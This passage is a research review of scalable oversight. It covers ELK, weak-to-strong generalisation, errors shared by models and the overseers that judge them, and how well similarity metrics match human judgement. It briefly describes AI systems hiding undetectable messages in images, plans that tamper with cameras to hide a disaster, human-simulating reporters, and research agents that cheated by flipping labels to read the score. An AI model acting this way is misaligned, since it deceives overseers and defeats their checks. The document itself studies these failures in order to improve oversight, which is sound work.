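A smarter overseer doesn't necessarily solve the problem with ratings. *Informed oversight* gives the example of a model that solves a sudoku and hands in only part of the grid. This partial answer is good if it can be extended to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but this sudoku has many solutions, and most of them conflict with the model's partial grid. The overseer is smarter than the model but doesn't have the rest of the model's grid.

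In that case, the overseer can reward the model for revealing the full solution and then check it directly. As a commenter on the post points out, other cases have no such short proof. If the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages, a model could prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but it has no similar way to prove that a picture is clean. An overseer who can't detect the messages has to give every picture the same score. Showing the overseer how the model produced the picture might help, but only if the overseer can understand the process.

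### Learning to predict the overseer

Training a model to imitate its overseer also rewards mistakes, because it favours a model that reproduces the overseer's errors over a more accurate one. In the earlier example, the model that was right 99% of the time matched the overseer, who was right 70% of the time, on about 693 questions in 1,000. A model that predicted the overseer perfectly would match on all 1,000 but be right on only 700.

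*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine during a disaster, and the AI's internal predictions may include the tampering. The goal is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using that information, but the reporter might instead become a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both strategies give the same answers on questions that people answer correctly, but only the simulator matches people's labels when they are fooled.

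Changing the reward to rule out simulating a person is difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the AI's internal state, since a simulator could otherwise ignore that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers and describe some possible world that fits the camera footage. This strategy is much simpler than reporting what the AI has represented whenever simulating a person is also much simpler.

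### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Whether models learn to copy their overseers' errors in practice is partly an experimental question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new questions and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

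$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

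The strong models nearly always beat their supervisors. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered only about 10% on the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. An extra training term rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. For the pair of models that differed most, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

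The strong model also copied some of its supervisor's errors. Its rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if it repeated some of those errors. When the gap between the two models was wide, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the existing theoretical explanations for why a student can beat its teacher. Part of the success may therefore come from stopping training before the student fully matches its supervisor.

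Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human overseers, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting people. To test an extreme case, they made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

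The kind of error also matters. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the strong model could learn the underlying pattern and become much more accurate than its labels. Systematic errors are harder for the model to avoid copying because they are easy to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator during training, including the evaluator's flaws, then replacing it with a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model.

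By 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by switching a predicted label and watching the score to learn the correct one, but their best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out enough of the model's knowledge, and they don't regard the result as a fundamental limit.

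Another approach drops the overseer's labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that reached 80% accuracy on a task where human labellers managed about 60%. This was as good as training on correct labels, and better than prompting the model with the human labels. But without an overseer's answers, the model has no indication of which question the overseer cares about. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods, along with others that use labels only from easier tasks. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems when the researchers added a note saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. On political statements, nearly all of them tracked the speaker's political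 leaning more closely than the truth, even when the prompt asked about truth.

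## Experiments on shared errors and on overseers who answer first

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student models learned some of their supervisors' mistakes from the labels. An overseer and a model can also make the same mistakes when neither has learned from the other, and the value of a match between their answers depends largely on how often this happens. Long before anyone used language models as overseers, software engineers tested whether separately written programs shared errors.

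### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. The versions run side by side, and a voting program uses the output that most of them produce. A system with three versions still works when one fails. An overseer who compares their own answer with a model's is in effect running two versions, which can reveal a disagreement but provide no majority to settle it.

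The usual estimates of how much voting among separately written versions of a program helps assume that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption on 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs that resembled realistic use. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on about 9,000. But different programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

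The size of the effect is clear from figures that Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, published later. In an average group of three programs, at least two failed together on about 40 inputs in a million. If programs that each fail with probability 0.0007 did so independently, the probability would be about

$$3 \times 0.0007^2 \approx 0.0000015$$

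or 1.5 in a million. Voting still helped, since 40 failures are far fewer than 700, but it reduced failures by a factor of about 18 instead of nearly 500. The gap was smaller in a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs. Groups of three failed about twice as often there as independence would predict, and the researchers again rejected independence.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own programs. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting program compares outputs, so what matters is whether two versions fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found such cases and attributed them to inputs that are difficult for several parts of a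 solution at once. For example, 29 February might expose a counting error in one calendar program and a mistake about weekdays in another.

Critics also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures, and this objection matters more for answer comparison. They counted a group as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if the wrong outputs were different. That makes sense for an aircraft, which needs a correct output, but for an overseer, a mismatch between two wrong answers is a useful warning. The experiment therefore shows that failures cluster on certain inputs, but not how often two failing programs would have given the same wrong output. It also covers only one programming problem.

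Correct programs can disagree too. In 1989, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson described one cause, the *consistent comparison problem*. Suppose an alarm should sound if three readings add up to more than 0.6, and the readings are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Most computers store these decimals only approximately. A program that adds the first two readings first gets 0.6000000000000001 and sounds the alarm, while one that adds the last two first gets 0.6 and doesn't. Neither program has a bug, but their outputs are opposites, so allowing for small differences between outputs doesn't help. Rounding the sum before comparing it with 0.6 only moves the problem to sums near a rounding boundary. An overseer can therefore falsely reject a correct answer, even to a yes-or-no question, if the answer depends on a borderline calculation.

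For decades, the expense of writing every program several times mostly limited this approach to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started to experiment with the approach again. How much the extra versions improve reliability depends on whether language models make the same mistakes.

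### Errors that language models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used data from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by the AI company HuggingFace. Knight and Leveson had not measured how often wrong answers matched.

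| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

These percentages correspond to $c$, the chance that two wrong answers match. A high $c$ weakens verification by comparison much more if the two models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, which these percentages don't measure. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate $c$ because they offer only a few wrong answers.

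Two models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, the agreement rate was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the models shared a company. Choosing an overseer from another company therefore does not ensure that its errors are independent of the model's. For example, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

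*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, from a benchmark of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Each question had ten options. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong ones, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from roughly that level to 100%. Where all 37 models agreed, an overseer who compared any two of them would have found a match, though some of those matches may reflect a mistake in the answer key.

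Overall agreement is a poor measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. If $A$ is how often two models agree, and $A_0$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, then

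$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The similarity score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues calculate $A$ from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that divide their probability between the same options count as similar even if their final choices differ.

Comparing answers can fail as verification even when CAPA is low. In the earlier example, the overseer repeats 60% of the model's errors, so a match is almost no evidence that the model's answer is correct. CAPA is still only between 0.2 and 0.3, because the two disagree so often on questions that the model gets right.

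Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. They also repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with 12 pairs of open models. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from their supervisors'. Part of the gain came from information specific to the supervisor. Students trained by the weak supervisor correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model missed even after training on correct labels.

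#### How many votes a panel is worth

A common response to unreliable overseers is to use several and count their votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. Kohli recorded each model's errors, calculated the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between pairs of models, and used a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

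$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models. Averaging $k$ correlated votes reduces random variation only as much as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. By the same formula, one model and one overseer with that correlation are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

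The correlation can also be translated into a figure that is more useful to an overseer. If two models each have an error rate $r$, then

$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = r + \phi(1 - r)$$

The nine models were wrong about 32% of the time on average. When one of them was wrong, another was typically wrong about 59% of the time.

The majority answer was still right more often when all nine models agreed (91% of 319 questions) than when they didn't (63%). But all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 questions, which nine independent models with these error rates would almost never do. On another 22 questions, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong options, so comparing their answers would have revealed a problem. The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model (72.0% versus 71.8%), while Kohli estimated that a vote among nine independent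 models would have reached about 94%.

Using models from different companies helped little here too. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies, and a panel with one model from each developer was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the nine models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Across three datasets, groups of ten human labels were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, although that estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

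Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The models were also correlated when they had to choose the better of two responses, a task with clearer answers.

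Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar dependence with newer models. Their main panel had five small open models, each run with two prompts, and its ten votes were worth about 3.5 independent votes. They then tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses, again asking them to pick the better response in each pair. These models were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and those of a small open one was only 0.07.

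We can use these averages to estimate what would happen if two overseers each checked 1,000 answers from a model that is right 92% of the time. One overseer is another frontier model with the same accuracy, and the other is a small open model that is right 66% of the time.

| Overseer | Model's errors | Errors that cause a mismatch | Right answers that cause a mismatch | Model right after a match |
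|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 80 | about 32 | about 32 | 95% |
| Small open model | 80 | about 44 | about 304 | 94% |

The weaker overseer catches more errors because it shares fewer of them, but it also disputes nearly ten times as many right answers. Someone who checked every mismatch would examine two answers per error found with the frontier model as overseer, and about eight with the small model. The comparison misses almost half of the model's errors with the small overseer and more with the frontier one.

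Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in panels of models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

The correlation of 0.56 is somewhat uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), because a model that is right 92% of the time makes only about 32 errors on 400 pairs. Mistakes in the labels could also inflate the correlation, because accurate models that all reject a wrong label appear to be wrong together.

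### People who answer before they accept

A human overseer may share fewer of a model's errors, but has to know enough to answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied people who knew less than the model they were using. In this design, called *sandwiching*, researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check how well they did.

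Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and the other about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. Working alone, people got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. When they could chat with the model, they beat their own earlier scores and beat the model's by about ten percentage points. Participants weren't told how to use the model, and some said they cross-examined it.

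In this small demonstration, five people worked on each task and answered 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had scored much higher than the others without help, because the design requires participants who know less than the model.

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If $k$ is the share of questions that a person knows and $m$ is the model's accuracy, assumed to be the same on all questions, this strategy is right on

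$$k + (1-k)m$$

of them, which beats the model by $k(1-m)$. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 57% alone, as Bowman's participants did. With a model that is right two-thirds of the time, deferring on the other questions would beat the model by 14 points. An improvement of ten points therefore doesn't require any skill at detecting the model's errors.

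The strategy becomes less useful as the model improves. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the same person would add at most 0.4 points. The person would add nothing if all the model's remaining errors were on questions they couldn't answer, and those are the errors for which people most need an oversight method.

In the exam conversations, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model, but not in the story questions, where people had no time to read the story and so couldn't already know the answer. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes even if people questioned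 the model carefully.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, using difficult questions with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better overall by accepting its answers. A group that also saw model-written arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the arguments helped people outperform the model.

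#### The main study

The main study gave people more time and asked them to commit to a view first. It had 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question:

1. The participant assigned a probability to each option.
2. They read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received research questions, written by the same model, that were meant to help them check the answer.
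3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). Participants' final scores averaged 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, which was not a significant difference. After hours of research, both groups scored slightly lower than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

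The first probabilities help to explain why. On average, participants gave the correct option odds equivalent to a probability of less than 54%. Comparing those first answers with the model's would have been almost useless as verification, even though the overseers answered independently, because they were little more accurate than a coin toss.

Answering first also didn't protect people from being swayed later. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

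Other evidence also suggests that the order matters. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* describes work by Agudo and colleagues (2024), who found that people who see a system's assessment first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong. An overseer who wants an independent comparison therefore has to keep their own first answer on record and use it for the comparison, because a match with a revised answer may only show that the model persuaded them.

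Every participant in the main study answered first, so the study can't show how much doing so helps. Measuring that would require a second group who saw GPT-4's answer straight away. Recchia and colleagues also caution that experts might do better, and that they tested only simple forms of assistance, not extended debates between models.

### Models that supply their own reference

A model used as an overseer can always produce an answer to compare with, whether or not that answer is correct. To test how this affects grading, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on the Helm leaderboard, used its answers as the answer key, and graded all the other models against that key. They could then compare each model's score with its true accuracy.

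The overseer overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is unavoidable, since even a perfect model would match only the overseer's right answers.

The first result is more revealing. Suppose the overseer is right with probability $q$, the model with probability $p$, and each question has four options. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, the measured score would differ from the true accuracy by

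$$\frac{(1-q)(1-4p)}{3}$$

This is negative for any model that does better than random guessing. For example, if the overseer is right 85% of the time, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score only 53%. Kim and colleagues found instead that weaker models scored too high, which means the overseer repeated enough of their errors to outweigh the right answers it rejected.

Kim and colleagues recommend measuring these errors separately for each pair of overseer and model, using questions with known answers. This requires trusted labels, which comparison was supposed to avoid. Kohli cites a proof that if the overseer is no more capable than the model, no statistical correction can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half.

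The problem remains even when the overseer doesn't write out a reference answer, because it still relies on what it knows. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to decide, without a reference answer, whether written answers from 39 other models were correct. All nine were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study can't show that similarity causes the generosity. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its overseer without making it less capable.

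Stronger models may also make errors that are harder for such an overseer to detect. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which an overseer model without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. The same overseer rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined how a model's ability to answer a question relates to its ability to grade answers to it. They collected human verdicts on 1,200 model responses, some of them to a new set of business and finance questions, including one that asks for a comparison of three ways for a company to report its stake in another. Models were poor at grading answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. A high overall rate of agreement with people can hide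 this, because it includes the questions that the overseer finds easy.

When Krumdick and colleagues gave the overseers correct reference answers written by people, the overseers' verdicts agreed much better with human verdicts, and they favoured their own answers less. A small model with good human references did better than GPT-4o with references written by a model. This suggests that the overseers had struggled mainly because they didn't know the right answer, since they could grade well once they had it. The method doesn't help with questions that no person can answer, because nobody can write a correct reference for them.

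## Studies that compare similarity scores with human judgement

Correct references helped the models in Krumdick and colleagues' study grade answers, but those models could also interpret an answer's meaning. Scores that take less computation, such as BLEU and BERTScore, only measure how similar an answer is to the reference. Researchers have often tested whether more similar answers are better, mostly with translations and summaries.

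### How the studies work

In a typical meta-evaluation, several systems translate or summarise the same texts, and researchers correlate a metric's scores with people's ratings. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, describe two ways of doing the calculation. Let $x_i^j$ be the metric's score for system $j$'s output on text $i$, and let $z_i^j$ be the human rating. With $N$ texts and $J$ systems,

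$$r_{\text{system}} = \text{Corr}\left([\bar{x}^1, \dots, \bar{x}^J],\ [\bar{z}^1, \dots, \bar{z}^J]\right)$$

$$r_{\text{segment}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Corr}\left([x_i^1, \dots, x_i^J],\ [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^J]\right)$$

where $\bar{x}^j$ and $\bar{z}^j$ are system $j$'s averages over all the texts. The system-level figure averages the scores and then correlates them, while the segment-level figure correlates the scores for each text and then averages the correlations.

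Averaging scores over many texts can greatly increase a metric's correlation with true quality. Suppose the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the metric adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. On a single text, the correlation across systems is about $0.25/\sqrt{0.25^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.24$. Averaging over 400 texts reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.05, and the correlation rises to 0.98.

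Averaging removes only errors that vary at random from text to text. If a metric gives scores that are too low for everything a particular system writes, averaging over more texts won't correct them.

### Early evidence against BLEU

Both kinds of error appear in an early critique of BLEU, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn's *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). BLEU gives credit for word sequences that match a reference, wherever they appear in the sentence. One of the paper's examples is a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks about a prisoner's flight to Miami. Ten of its adjacent pairs also appear in the reference translations. Cutting the sentence everywhere else leaves eight pieces, and rearranging them doesn't break any of the matching pairs. There are

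$$(18 - 10)! = 8! = 40{,}320$$

possible orders, all with at least about the same BLEU score. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". For some sentences in the paper's data, the number of orders exceeds $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing can also change freely, so "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" at no cost.

Real translation systems rarely produce such nonsense, and the number of possible orders falls as a translation gets closer to the reference. But Callison-Burch and colleagues also found failures in practice. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. It used paraphrases that don't count as matches under BLEU, such as "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". BLEU scores explained only 14% of the variation in how much of the meaning people thought each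 of the seven entries preserved, compared with 87% without the entry that people ranked first.

English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries came from similar statistical systems, most of them tuned to increase BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore tested a fully automatic system that used hand-written rules. They compared it with a statistical system that they had weakened, by training it on a sixty-fourth of the data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than the rule-based system's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated the rule-based one.

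"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work very differently. The same problem appeared with language models. Dai and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which GPT-3's summaries scored much lower on automatic metrics than those of the best specially trained models of the time, although people preferred GPT-3's. An overseer's answer and a model's answer may differ in style at least as much as those summaries did.

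### The WMT contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the largest regular test of translation metrics. In 2025 the test covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with reference translations, and about 20 translation systems for each pair. Lavie and colleagues judged the metrics by two measures.

The system-level measure was *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of translation systems, it estimates the certainty that one is better than the other, first from the human ratings and then from the metric's scores. The closer the two estimates are, the more credit the metric gets. If people find two systems almost equal, a metric that strongly favours one of them loses credit even if it picks the right one.

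At segment level, the researchers used *accuracy with ties*. People compare two translations of the same passage and either prefer one or rate them equally, and the metric is correct if its scores match that judgement. Since most metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, the researchers treat small differences as ties and choose the cut-off that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

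The table shows selected results for the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1 compares embeddings, much as BERTScore does, and chrF counts matching runs of characters instead of words. TASER is a set of instructions for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Method | What it uses | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | translation, source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with reference | translation, source, reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
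| Claude 4 | translation, source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER without reference | translation, source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | translation, reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | translation, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | translation, reference | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | translation, reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Translation-only baseline | translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only baseline | source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

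Language models were best at ranking whole systems, but simple similarity scores were best at comparing individual translations. This surprised the organisers, because trained metrics had led in recent years. They caution that they chose difficult, paragraph-length texts, which left fewer segments to score, and included a wider range of languages. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with an ordinary count of correctly ordered systems hardly changed the ranking, so the choice of system-level measure doesn't explain why the simple scores did well.

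The source-only baseline doesn't use the translation, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and is right only when people also rated two translations equally. Its accuracy of 0.193 means that people gave equal ratings to about 19% of pairs. Random guessing that never predicted a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of all pairs. The leading metrics reached a segment-level accuracy of about 56%.

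The translation-only baseline, which uses neither the source nor the reference, reached 49%. It can measure fluency but not whether a translation has the right meaning. A metric could therefore do much better than chance in this test and still be useless for catching a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

Ties may also explain part of the language models' poor segment-level results, because a model that gives many translations the same round number gets no credit whenever people saw a difference between them. Claude 4's accuracy was 35%, lower than a coin toss would give, even though it ranked whole systems well.

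#### The 2026 results

In October 2026, language models scored highest at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the contest's results for eight language directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash, without a reference translation, scored 0.924 at system level and 0.736 at segment level, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF and 0.858 and 0.496 for BERTScore.

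The segment-level figures aren't comparable with those from 2025. The new measure correlates the difference between two translations' metric scores with the difference between their human ratings. It accounts for the size of the differences and treats a tie as a difference of zero instead of a wrong verdict. The organisers also introduced a new way of collecting the human ratings. Some of the language models' apparent progress may therefore come from changes to the contest.

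The type of reference also varied by language pair. It could be a human translation, a machine translation corrected by a person, or a fully automatic translation, and some pairs had no reference (WMT, 2026). Similarity to an automatic reference measures agreement between two machines, which may make the same errors.

### Several references, or none

One remedy for questions with many correct answers is to compare the model's answer with several references and keep the best score. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues tested this on everyday conversations in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019). In one conversation, a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The original reply is "When was this break-in?", but the operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or promise to send someone.

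Four models and a person each replied to 100 conversations, and crowd workers rated the replies. The researchers then scored every reply against one reference and against five. They measured how well the scores agreed with the workers' ratings using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Moving from one reference to five raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.21 for a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs, and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and related word forms. Three of the four models had a higher average score than the person on this version of BLEU when one reference was used, but the person had the highest average when five were used.

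The correlation with human judgement rose most over the first three to five references and levelled off at about eight. It was still weak at that point, though Gupta and colleagues were scoring dialogue models that are now very old.

In the earlier example with five equally good answers, one randomly chosen reference matches a correct answer 20% of the time, while five independently chosen references include a match about 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$). But the overseer has to write five correct answers instead of one, and a wrong answer also has five chances to match. If there are thousands of good answers, five references barely help unless the score also gives credit for partial similarity.

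*References Matter* (2025) measured how similar people's summaries of the same text are to each other. The average score on a version of ROUGE was below 29 out of 100 in each of three collections. The choice of reference also changed which systems ranked highest. In a collection of news articles, one version of ROUGE needed between five and ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one.

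Adding references brought the scores closer to human judgement in one collection but not in the other. On the news articles, summarised by 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, each extra reference improved the correlation for individual summaries. On 48 documents of various kinds, summarised by four language models, extra references had no effect or made the correlation slightly worse. The correlations were weak or absent in both collections.

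One possible reason is that the language models' summaries were all good. In the earlier example, the segment-level correlation was low because the systems differed little in quality compared with the metric's error. If the standard deviation of their quality had been 1 instead of 0.25, the same metric would have had a correlation of 0.71. The references may also have been worse than the outputs, since the three raters typically rated the language models' summaries higher than those by the people who wrote the references. But the two collections also differed in subject matter and number of systems, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

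Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, studied a more open-ended task, in which an AI system answers a question about data with a chart and a short explanation. Two experts rated 120 responses. Similarity between the explanation and a reference text was a poor guide to their ratings:

| Method | Correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 |
| BERTScore | 0.46 |
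| Direct checks, median of 13 | 0.60 |

The direct checks don't use a reference. One recalculates the chart's values from the underlying data, and another looks for the filters and sorting the user requested. In one example, the user asked for the top ten customers by profit. The system plotted sales instead, but described the result as "the most profitable customers in 2023". That description could closely match a correct reference, but the check of the chart's fields catches the mistake.

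Purpose-built comparisons with a reference did about as well as the direct checks on 11 of the 13 criteria, although 120 responses are too few to detect small differences. This suggests that much of the problem with BLEU and BERTScore was what they compared, not only that they used a reference. Palani and Setlur also examined 36 responses on which the purpose-built comparison and the direct checks disagreed substantially. Of these, 44% were valid alternatives to the reference, and only 24% contained a true error. The experts had trained in the framework behind the direct checks, which may have made their ratings agree better with those checks.

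### From a correlation to a verdict

Even a correlation of 0.6 between a metric's scores and human judgement would make the metric a poor basis for accepting or rejecting individual answers. Suppose people would reject the worst 100 of 1,000 answers, and that quality and metric score both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6. If the overseer rejects the 100 lowest-scoring answers, they catch about 39 of the bad ones, miss the other 61, and reject 61 good answers. To catch 90 of the bad answers, the overseer would have to reject about half of all the answers, including about 410 good ones.

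The correlation also doesn't show which bad answers the metric fails to catch. A metric could rank ordinary answers well but miss a rare, disastrous kind of error, and the correlation would hardly change.

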